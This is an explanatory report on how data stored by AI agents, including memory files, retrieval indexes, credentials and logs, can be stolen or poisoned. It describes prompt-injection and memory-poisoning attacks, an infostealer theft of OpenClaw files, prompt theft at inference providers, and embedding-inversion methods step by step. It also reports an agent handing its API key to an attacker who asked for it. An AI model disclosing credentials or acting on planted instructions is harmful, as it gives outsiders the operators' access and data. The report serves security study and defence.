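# Data stored with AI agents as a target for theft and tampering

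## What does an AI agent store, and how do stored data shape what it does?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions using tools such as email, files or databases. Companies use agents to answer customers and write software, and individuals use them to manage their mail and calendars. Between sessions, the agent or its operator stores standing instructions, notes about users, documents to search, passwords and records of past conversations. These data shape what the agent does next, so an intruder who alters them may change its behaviour without changing its code. A thief who copies them may learn private facts or pose as the agent.

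Stored data matter this much because a language model keeps nothing from one use to the next. The model is a mathematical function that takes a text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It produces an answer by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights, by adjusting them over a vast quantity of example text, and in ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. A model that handled a complaint on Monday therefore has no record of it on Tuesday, unless another program saved a note and adds it to the model's context, which is the text the model receives for one step. Information particular to one agent, such as whom it works for, what it may do and what happened last week, normally has to be supplied in the context. The main alternative is to train the model further on the operator's own examples.

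### One request from start to finish

The shop in this example is invented, but the sequence of events is typical. An online shop for kitchen goods runs a refund agent. A customer, Maya, writes that her £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back.

Before the model receives Maya's message, the program around it loads the agent's configuration, which sets the agent's model, the tools it may call, its permissions and its system prompt. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the program puts before the user's request every time the model runs. This shop's system prompt instructs the model to ask for a photograph of any damage and to pass refunds above £100 to a member of staff. The program also loads memory, the notes about users, tasks or past events that an agent saves and reads again in later sessions. The agent's notes on Maya include her preference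 for email and her refund for a toaster in March.

Next the agent needs the policy on damaged goods. The shop has several hundred pages of policies and manuals, too many to put into every context, so the agent uses retrieval, which means searching stored documents or memories and adding the best matches to the context. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Ahead of time, software cuts the documents into chunks. Chunk size is a compromise, because a large chunk mixes several subjects and a small one can separate a rule from its exceptions. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning have similar numbers, and a vector database stores these lists. When Maya's message arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the database finds the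 stored lists closest to it.

"Closest" often means the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and d that of a chunk. The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in q and d and adds up the results; |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Maya's message is (3, 4), a chunk on damaged goods is (4, 3) and a chunk on delivery times is (5, 0). All three have length 5. The damaged-goods chunk scores (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96 and the delivery chunk (3×5 + 4×0)/25 = 0.6, so the first ranks higher. The operator picks a number k, the database returns the k best chunks, and a second model may re-rank them. The score measures only closeness of meaning,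 so a forged refund policy would score about as well as the real one.

The program now combines the system prompt, the notes, the chunks and Maya's message into one text, and the model produces the next step. That step can be a reply to Maya or a request to use a tool, in this case to refund £40 on a particular order. The model cannot move money itself, so the surrounding program sends the request to the payment service with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use the service. The payment service checks the credential but does not receive the conversation that led to the request, so it may also accept refund requests from anyone else who presents the same credential.

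Afterwards the program writes the messages, the tool call and its result to a log. The agent may also save a note that Maya has now had two refunds, which will load the next time she writes. Months later the shop might pick out well-handled conversations and train a new version of the model on them. One email can therefore end up in the log, the agent's saved notes and the training data.

### Instructions and data in the same text

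The model receives the shop's rules and Maya's email as a single stretch of text. This makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The Record, reporting a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate. The system may follow the line as a command instead of reading it as part of the document.

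Older software has a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in a database. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains, stop the database engine from interpreting any visitor's input as an instruction. A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers try to add one by filtering out suspected injections, marking which passages are data, and training models to give priority to the real instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these methods as overlaying a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable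 deputy", meaning a helper with powers of its own that an outsider can persuade to use them for the outsider's benefit.

Any text an agent stores can work as an instruction once the agent retrieves it into its context, including a sentence in a policy document or a customer note.

### The files of a real agent

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and connects to services such as email and payments. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), it was the most widely deployed agent of its kind in early 2026, with more than 220,000 installations. Much of what makes each installation different is stored in plain text files, in a folder that OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes as the agent's home. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. IDENTITY.md gives its name, and USER.md describes the owner's preferences, relationships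 and current projects. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, including how the agent should use its memory. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and a separate file for each day holds rougher notes.

OpenClaw builds a new system prompt for every run and appends the main files to it, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes the starting context as the contents of the workspace files followed by the owner's request. Because the files come first, a single write to them can govern what the agent does in later sessions. The agent usually searches daily notes when it needs them instead of loading them at the start. The search combines embedding similarity with keyword matching, and a background process promotes the most useful material into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* also describes a recent precaution: the program leaves MEMORY.md or USER.md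 out of the automatic load if its records mark the file as untrusted. The search index is an ordinary database file. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study, found chunks of text stored there alongside their embeddings, so a thief who copies the file can read the text without reconstructing it from the embeddings.

Unlike the agent's other stored files, the skills folder can contain programs. A skill is a capability that the owner can install from a public marketplace. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes it as a short instruction file, optionally bundled with scripts or other code. Wang and colleagues point out that such scripts run directly on the owner's machine without the model inspecting them. They class skills as the agent's capability, MEMORY.md as its knowledge and the other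 four files as its identity. In their live tests, altering any one of these groups sharply raised the rate of harmful actions.

Credentials and conversation transcripts are stored outside the workspace, in a neighbouring part of the disk. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that OpenClaw keeps access keys and tokens there in plain text. The separation gives limited protection because the workspace is only the default working folder, and the agent's tools can reach the rest of the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines them to a closed-off area. OpenClaw also acknowledges that the safety wording in its system prompt guides the model but enforces nothing. Likewise, the refund agent's system prompt may state a £100 limit, but the model can still exceed it unless the payment tool refuses larger sums.

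A hosted company system keeps the same kinds of data in other places. The system prompt may be a row in a database, memory may sit in a store that serves every customer, and keys are often kept in a dedicated service for secrets. Maya cannot open any of these, but one altered system prompt affects all customers at once, and their private data is stored close together. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users in which searches of a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another. Either splitting the store by user or checking who owned each entry blocked the leak. *ShadowMerge* (2026) describes an attack in which someone with an ordinary account plants a false relation in shared memory through normal conversation, and the agent later retrieves it for another user.

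### What reading, changing or losing each store would do

For the refund agent, the possible consequences look like this.

| Store and contents | If someone reads it | If someone changes it | If it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration: system prompt, tool list, model choice, permissions | The reader learns the refund limit and the checks that precede a payment | The agent may approve refunds that the shop forbids | The agent stops, or runs without its rules |
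| Memory: notes on customers and past cases | Private facts about Maya and others leak | The agent may take a false note, such as a standing approval, as true | The agent has no record of earlier promises and refunds |
| Documents and embeddings: policies, manuals and their search index | Internal policies leak, and embeddings may reveal the text behind them | Retrieval can bring a false rule into the context | The agent finds no policy and may guess |
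| Credentials: keys for the payment, email and order services | The holder can use those services as if he were the agent | Actions fail, or go through an account that the attacker controls | The agent cannot act until the shop issues new keys |
| Logs: messages, tool calls and results | Names, addresses and complaints of many customers leak | Investigators reconstruct a false history | The shop cannot establish what the agent did |
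| Training data: past cases with approved answers | Customers' words and the shop's way of deciding cases leak | The next model may learn the wrong behaviour | The shop cannot repeat or examine the training |

The last three columns match the classic aims of information security. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that the data remain accurate and that only people with permission have changed them. Availability means that those who need the data can get them. An agent's data can lose integrity without any intruder. Lin and colleagues describe a summarising program, authorised to write to memory, that turns a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. The aims can also conflict, because a filter that rejects every doubtful memory will reject some useful ones. With credentials, a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity,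 since someone who reads a key to the order database may then be able to change the orders.

### Three kinds of attacker

Poisoning is changing stored data so that an agent or model later behaves as the attacker wants. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) classifies poisoning attacks on memory partly by whether the attacker or the agent itself writes the bad entry. This distinction is just as useful for the other stores.

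An attacker with direct access can open the store, for example with a stolen database password or through malicious software on the owner's laptop. He can then write any entry he likes, without having to get a model to save it. *MAFIA* (2026) argues that researchers assume such access too readily, because outside users of deployed agents lack database privileges. This objection seems right for the refund agent but is less persuasive for OpenClaw, whose memory consists of text files that other programs running under the owner's account can normally open.

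A content-only attacker can reach the agent only through ordinary inputs such as emails, web pages, chat messages and uploaded files, so the agent itself has to write the attacker's content into its memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates a user's preference and asks for outgoing invoices to go to an extra address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference may send every later invoice to that address too, long after the email has left its context.

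Insiders and suppliers already have a legitimate role in the system. They include the employee who maintains the refund policies, the contractor who prepares training examples, and the author of a skill. They may control only one store, but their changes arrive through the proper channel and look like any other update.

An attacker can move between these positions. *ASTELD* lists three ways to alter SOUL.md or MEMORY.md: prompt injection, a malicious skill and direct file access. The first two can produce much the same edit as the third. Similarly, a customer who could only send the refund agent messages would gain direct access to the database if one of those messages led the agent to disclose the password.

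The meaning of a published attack success rate depends largely on the access the attacker is assumed to have. The rate is the share of test runs in which an attack achieves what the study defines as success, but studies begin at different stages of an attack. The survey by Lin and colleagues reports that an attack called AgentPoison succeeds at least 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the records poisoned, but its attacker can write to the store. The figure covers only what happens once the poisoned records are in place, not how an outsider would get them there. *MemForm* (2026) likewise treats direct control of saved content as a stronger assumption than influence over the experiences from which an agent forms its memories.

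Content-only attacks have to succeed at several stages, and failures at each stage compound. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker control of only one tool result, then tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Before they optimised the planted text, some trace of it entered memory in 61% to 99% of runs, but the agent acted on it in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. In Graphiti, which stores facts as relations between people and things, the trace entered memory in 98% of runs, but the search retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 23% of those, or about 8% overall. The success rate also depends on what is counted, since the same attack worked at least once in 25% of runs. InjecMEM, another attack in the survey by Lin and colleagues, succeeds 76.6% of the time when the search retrieves the planted memory, but 35.6% of the time when the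 attack must also get that memory retrieved.

The uncertainty about insiders and suppliers concerns an even earlier step in the attack. A test that starts with a malicious skill already in the folder can measure what the skill does, but not how many owners would have installed it.

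## What can a thief do with an agent's chat logs, memory files and keys?

A thief who copies the refund agent's files can learn private or business facts from the logs and notes, such as Maya's address, and can use the keys to act in the shop's name. The shop can stop further misuse of the keys by cancelling them, which makes every copy useless, but it has no way to take back an address.

People are more likely to notice the theft of a key than the theft of a conversation. The thief or a buyer eventually has to use the key, and the service that accepts it normally records each use. Anyone who has copied a conversation can read it on their own computer without leaving a trace on the system it came from. Published cases therefore probably understate the theft of conversations more than the theft of keys.

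### Why a copied key usually works

Most keys for AI services are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever presents them. A copy therefore works as well as the original until the key expires or its owner cancels it. Red Canary, a security company, points out that a thief can keep using a key indefinitely if it has no expiry date.

Some services accept a token only from certain network addresses, or require the sender to sign each request with a private key, a secret number that is never sent with the request. A thief who has only the token then cannot use it. But signing gives little protection when the private key is an ordinary file on the same disk as the token, because malicious software can copy both.

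An attacker stole a bearer token in March 2026 from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, and METR disclosed the theft on 31 August. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026), a METR researcher was running agents on a rented server behind a Google login. The server's web app, which an AI had largely written, had a flaw that silently turned off the login and left the agents' control page open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its key, and the agent provided it.

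The attacker used the stolen key for three weeks on publicly available models. Without free credits from the model provider, METR would have owed about $600,000, or some $28,600 a day. Nobody noticed at first because METR's own experiments also involve heavy usage and the key had no spending cap. The missing cap therefore contributed as much to the size of the loss as the theft did. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information, so the harm came almost entirely from use of the key.

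### One break-in, several services

METR's key gave access to one account. An agent that handles someone's email, files and payments needs a key to each, and a thief who finds one of those keys may find the others too.

Storing all of a shop's keys with one agent makes it far more likely that a thief gets every key. Suppose the shop keeps five keys in five separate places, and a thief has an independent 1% chance of getting into each. He gets all five with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If one agent holds all five and the thief has the same 1% chance of getting into its store, he gets all five with probability 1%. He steals 0.05 keys on average either way, though separate storage gives him a better chance of getting at least one key, 4.9% against 1%.

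That loss can be worse than five separate losses combined. The thief can learn from the order database which customers are waiting for a refund, then use the email account to write to them from the shop's real address. The email account may also receive password-reset links for other services. An agent's keys often duplicate access that staff already have, so the agent adds another place from which that access can be stolen.

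SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, counted hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations that anyone can reach over the internet. Many of them may have no flaw that would let an attacker in. But the company argues that an attacker who can run his own code on one doesn't need to break into several systems. The Hacker News quotes it as saying, "They need one exposed service that already has authority to act." An intruder who controls a running agent can use its keys without copying them.

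### The OpenClaw infection of February 2026

The best-documented theft of an agent's entire set of files came to light in February 2026, when Hudson Rock, a company that sells intelligence on infostealers, reported that one had copied the OpenClaw files from a victim's computer. An infostealer is malicious software that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable files and sends them to its operator. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that this one was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since 2018.

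The stolen files let a thief do quite different things. The gateway in the first row is the part of OpenClaw that receives requests and passes them to the agent.

| File | What Hudson Rock described in it | What a thief could do | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | The owner's email address, the location of the workspace and a gateway token | Connect to the agent from elsewhere, or send it requests while posing as the owner's own software | A remote connection works only if the gateway's port is open to the network |
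| device.json | The public and private keys of the owner's device | Sign messages as that device, and perhaps reach encrypted logs or linked cloud services | Other checks must accept the signature; Hudson Rock writes "potentially" |
| SOUL.md | The agent's persona and limits, with an instruction to be "bold with internal actions" | Learn what the agent does without asking | The agent must follow the file |
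| AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md | No specific entries | Read about the owner's days, messages and appointments | The agent must have recorded them |

Hudson Rock observed the theft and the contents of the first three files. It inferred the consequences in the third column, and it doesn't report anyone connecting to the agent or signing anything with the stolen key. It writes that the memory files "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar events, based on instructions in SOUL.md that encourage the agent to read, organise and learn. This is weak evidence, because a newly installed agent could have the same instructions. Hudson Rock also counts AGENTS.md as a memory file, although OpenClaw uses it for operating instructions. Hudson Rock's most sweeping claim, that a thief could combine the files to totally compromise the victim's digital identity, comes from an automated assessment by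 its own AI system.

It is also unclear whether the thief was targeting the agent. Hudson Rock says that the infostealer had no special component for OpenClaw and took the files with a general routine that looks for certain file types and folder names. It concludes that the malware found the agent's files by accident. Yet it gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of the names on the routine's list, which would suggest that somebody had OpenClaw in mind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* said that attackers now appeared to be actively hunting for the agent's secrets, but one infection is not enough to establish that.

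The case shows that ordinary malware can take an agent's keys, instructions and memory together. How often this happens is unknown, because the case involves only one victim and Hudson Rock doesn't say how many of the infected computers it monitors have OpenClaw users. The company also has a commercial interest in its prediction that criminals would soon build dedicated tools for stealing agents.

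### What conversations and memories disclose

A much larger store of conversations was open to the public in October 2026. The company 302.ai, which gives customers access to other firms' models, had left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud readable by anyone. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files there, totaling 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Most of the volume was images, video and audio. Just over 144,000 files, less than 1% of the total, were chat logs with the user's prompts, the model's answers, the time and the cost. About 26,000 more were compressed files containing conversation summaries and documents that users had attached.

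Some of the logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, probably because users had typed them in. Others came from a sex-doll maker's customer-support chatbot. Those customers had dealt with the manufacturer and may never have heard of 302.ai, just as Maya doesn't know which companies process her complaint about the kettle.

Cybernews found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened or downloaded the files, and 302.ai took them offline after the researchers got in touch. But an outsider who finds an open storage area normally can't see who else has visited it. Only the owner's access records could show that, if the owner kept any. The discovery therefore shows how much a thief could have taken, but not how many thefts occurred. Researchers who search for open storage also tend to report the large and embarrassing cases.

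Saved memories can reveal more than any one of the messages behind them, because the agent combines details from different conversations. Suppose Maya asks in January for deliveries after 8 p.m., orders a toddler-proof cupboard lock in March, and in June has her parcels sent to her sister's address "for now". None of these messages is very private. But the agent might save a note that Maya works late, has a toddler and has been staying with her sister since June, possibly after a separation. She never mentioned a separation, and the guess may be wrong, but a thief can read it in one line beside her name, without having to find three messages among thousands in the logs and connect them himself.

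Accumulated facts can also identify a person whose name is missing. If the facts are independent of one another, the expected number of people who fit all of them is

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where N is the size of the population and each p is the share of people for whom one fact is true. Take a city of 500,000 in which 1 person in 50 lives in a certain district, 1 in 20 works at night and 1 in 25 has a two-year-old. Any one of these facts leaves at least 10,000 candidates. All three leave 500,000/(50 × 20 × 25) = 20. A fourth fact that is true of 1 person in 40 brings the expected number down to 0.5, so the person in the notes is quite likely to be the only match. Real facts overlap, since young families tend to live in the same districts, and the true number of matches is then usually higher.

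The logs are still more useful to a thief for some purposes, because they hold exact words, attachments and everything the agent left out of its notes, including any passwords that users pasted in. Neither the OpenClaw infection nor the 302.ai exposure shows how much more a thief learns from an agent's notes than from its raw conversations.

Passwords in logs connect the two kinds of harm. In November 2026, Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers that prompts they had sent to its servers in June and July had leaked. Cornelißen explains in *Dragos* (2026) that an AI coding agent working on a public software project had published a token there for one of Together AI's private data stores. Somebody used the token to download saved samples of customers' prompts, then searched them for credentials.

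### Keys planted in prompts

An agent's stored data can also leak from companies that its operator has never dealt with. Most agents use a model run by an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. At every step, they send the provider the whole context, including any loaded notes and documents. Some send it through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. Each company that handles a request can read its full text.

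Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested what happens to such requests between July and November 2026. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). The team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web links and credentials. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that the credentials included real keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts with full logging. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it meant that somebody had read that prompt, and Dragos could tell which model, router and privacy setting were involved.

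Attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case they took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and with them a couple of hundred AWS keys. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they tested some keys within hours, listed the accounts' stored files, searched for more secrets and tried to create new users to keep access if the original key stopped working. At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some flagged "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider should not store the prompt after processing it.

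Dragos infers that the attacker in the largest theft was copying traffic as it arrived, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. If so, the retention setting could not have helped, because the copying happened before it applied. Moore's team also thinks that the attackers almost certainly took real customers' requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. That inference is reasonable because the providers handled those requests alongside the bait, but the planted keys can prove only the theft of Dragos's own prompts.

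Sellers on one marketplace for AI services collected customers' prompts without breaking into any system. They offered models at the lowest prices and switched on request logging. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's servers.

A planted link is weaker evidence than a planted key, because a program can open a link automatically without anyone reading the prompt. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos does not name opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those with a privacy setting. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax attributed visits from its own service to automated security monitoring, which it said had extracted links from some requests and opened them. But one of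 Dragos's links appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

In response, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 of the model services it lists, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

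At least three providers were breached. The experiment would miss a thief who copied prompts for their other contents and never tried the keys. It also doesn't show how common breaches are. Estimating that would require knowing how many providers Dragos tested and how much of the world's traffic they carry, and two million prompts full of planted secrets are not a sample of ordinary use. Dragos also mapped about 2,000 request routes, and several hundred of them included a system that it could not identify. That proportion is closer to a measure of frequency, but it counts undisclosed intermediaries, most of which may be harmless.

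### Decoy servers

Other researchers study thieves with decoy servers, or honeypots, which imitate badly protected computers and record what visitors do. Amazon's threat intelligence team runs a network of them called MadPot. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the team reported in November 2026 that attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for finding security weaknesses, against decoys posing as LiteLLM and Dify. LiteLLM passes requests to many model providers and Dify is a platform for building AI applications, so a single server of either kind may hold keys to several services. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes the target more broadly as any exposed gateway that holds keys. Dragos also saw ARTEX in use, but in that case one of the thieves used it only to confirm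 that keys he already held still worked.

Amazon's records are good evidence that attackers have used AI to automate the search for keys. But the records come from decoys, not victims. Decoys are meant to be found and are deliberately weakly protected, so the share of attacks that succeed against them doesn't show how often attacks on real servers succeed.

Decoys can also show how quickly a thief uses a stolen key. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) planted AWS credentials on decoy machines, and a thief took 53 of them in six days. The thief tried each one on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds of stealing it, so cancelling a key the next morning would not prevent its first use. The thief's script also requested the configuration files of several AI coding tools by name. This partly supports Hudson Rock's prediction, although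 the script was searching web servers rather than infected laptops.

Sekoia, another security company, set up a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents. One attacker stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to misuse the agent.

Counting addresses in data from such networks can overstate the number of thieves. hrbrmstr believed that the six network addresses in his case belonged to one operator with one script. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that 14 decoy AI servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. His company, Vectoral, uses the data for its fraud-detection product. Roughly three-quarters of the requests only checked what a server had, such as its models or software versions, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. The first malicious request arrived within five hours,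 which suggests that an operator who leaves a server open by mistake has little time to notice.

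## Can private text be recovered from stolen embeddings?

A thief who copies an agent's vector database without the original documents can often turn some of its embeddings, which are lists of numbers, back into text. Researchers call this embedding inversion. In laboratory tests it has recovered many short texts word for word, and names or the general subject from longer ones. How much a thief can recover depends mostly on the length of the text, whether they can use the embedding model that produced the numbers, and how many guesses they can check.

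### Why an embedding is not a one-way hash

Embeddings look like gibberish, but they don't protect text the way a cryptographic hash does. A hash function turns a text into a short code that nobody can turn back into the text, which is why websites store hashes of passwords. Changing one letter of a password changes the whole code, so a guess that is wrong by one letter looks no better than a random guess. A thief can only try complete passwords until one matches.

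An embedding must do the opposite, because search works only if texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A thief who holds the embedding of Maya's complaint can embed a guess and measure how close the two embeddings are. "My kettle arrived broken" will score higher than "Where is my parcel?", so he keeps the first and tries to improve it. Without this feedback the task would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000³², or about 10¹⁴³, possible texts of 32 tokens.

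An embedding is also large enough to hold exact wording, at least for short texts. Identifying one token out of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so 32 tokens take at most about 480 bits. A vector of 768 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, holds 24,576 bits. A chunk of 2,000 tokens could need nearly 30,000 bits, more than the vector holds, although ordinary prose is predictable and needs far fewer. An embedding model may not use this capacity to preserve wording, so researchers had to test whether it does.

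### Guess, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built a method called vec2text on this feedback. They assumed that the thief has a stolen vector and can send any text he likes to the embedding model that produced it. The method has four steps:

1. A language model trained on millions of passages and their embeddings takes the stolen vector and produces a first guess.
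2. The thief sends the guess to the embedding model and gets back its vector.
3. He compares the two vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 means that he has almost certainly found the text, because different texts rarely share an embedding.
4. If the similarity is lower, a second language model, the corrector, takes both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and produces a new guess. The thief returns to step 2.

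Suppose the stolen vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the first guess has the embedding (1, 0). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6×1 + 0.8×0 = 0.6. Subtracting the guess from the stolen vector gives (−0.4, 0.8), which shows the corrector that the guess's first number is too high and its second too low. The next guess has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The third has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and scores 1. The thief can change the numbers only by changing the words, so the corrector has to learn from examples which changes in wording move the vector in the right direction.

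In one test, the target was a Wikipedia sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass that included his date and place of birth. The first guess had his name and birth month right but the day, year and town wrong, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess corrected the year, the third differed from the original only by a missing comma, and the fourth was exact.

The first guess was never exactly right for 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. After 50 rounds of correction, 41% of the guesses matched the original passage exactly. Beam search, which keeps several candidates in each round instead of one, raised the share to 92%. With an older OpenAI embedding model, the same procedure exactly recovered 61% of texts of about 32 tokens, but only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens.

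A thief may not need to recover a text exactly. Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2text on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. The patients' real names had been removed, and other researchers had put invented ones in their place. Vec2text reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly but recovered the full name in 89% of them. It recovered specialised medical terms less reliably than common words.

### Commercial embedding models in 2026

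Many companies now use newer embedding models than those in the 2023 tests. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and also tested GTR-base. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

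| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts are requests that people typed to a chatbot, such as questions about symptoms, not patient records. Many begin in the same few ways, so the inversion model may predict part of the sentence without using the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without an embedding, which would have shown how much of the text the model can predict this way. It could predict "What are the symptoms of", but it is unlikely to predict the right disease repeatedly. Code may be harder to recover because one wrong bracket prevents an exact match, though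 they did not test this explanation.

The 47.4% comes from a sample of 800 texts, which gives it a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include randomness in training. Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack once for each embedding model, and a second run might have given different figures. This randomness probably doesn't explain the gap between 47.4% and 14.8%, but it might explain the gap between 9.8% and 7.0% for code.

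The 47.4% and vec2text's 92% come from different attacks and tests, so they don't show that newer embeddings leak half as much. GTR-base appears in both studies, and its result fell from 92% to between 6% and 15% although the embedding model had not changed. Longer texts don't explain the drop, since 60 to 80 characters is usually fewer than 32 tokens. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, whereas vec2text reached 92% with 50 rounds and beam search. They also trained on web passages and tested on other kinds of text, while Morris and colleagues trained and tested on passages from the same Wikipedia collection. Under equal conditions, the OpenAI model leaked more than GTR-base in every category. A more thorough search would probably raise all the figures in the table.

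The attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours of training on five graphics cards. A thief has to do this training only once, because the trained attack works on any database that uses the same embedding model.

### Identifying the embedding model

Vec2text is of little use to a thief who doesn't know which embedding model to query, but the thief can often find out. The agent's configuration may name the model, and the length of the vectors narrows the choice, since mistral-embed produces vectors of 1,024 numbers and text-embedding-3-small normally produces vectors of 1,536.

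*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a way to identify a system's embedding model from search results alone, if the system searches a public collection such as Wikipedia. The attacker indexes the same collection with each model on a list of candidates, sends a query to the real system, and checks which candidate returns the same documents. To compare two sets of results, the attacker uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 4, the index is 2/4 = 0.5, and the attacker can rule that candidate out. Strings of random letters and instructions such as "Short answer only" can be useful queries, because no document matches them well and different models rank different documents closest. Some queries still separated the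 candidates when a second model re-ranked the results. The attack fails if the right model is missing from the list, or if the attacker has no copy of the documents, as with a shop's internal policies.

### Translating vectors from an unknown model

The thief may be able to translate the stolen vectors into those of a model he has, even if he never identifies the model that produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a method called vec2vec. The thief needs no access to the unknown model and no examples of texts paired with their vectors, but he must know roughly what the documents are, for instance that they are in English.

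Different embedding models usually give unrelated numbers to the same sentence. When Jha and colleagues compared models built on different underlying networks, the cosine similarity between their embeddings of the same text was close to 0. But all the models are trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, so the pattern of distances is much the same. Suppose one model gives two sentences the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and another gives them (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The vectors differ, but the cosine similarity between the two sentences is 0.6 in both models. The second model's space is the first rotated by 90 degrees, and a thief who works out the rotation can convert every vector from one space to the other.

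Vec2vec looks for such a conversion with neural networks. One small network for each model, an adapter, converts its vectors into a shared space, and another converts vectors from the shared space back into that model's format. The thief trains the networks on the stolen vectors and on vectors that he makes from other texts with his own model. Training pushes the translations to meet several conditions at once:

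- Translated vectors should look genuine. A further network tries to tell them from real ones, and the translator learns to defeat it.
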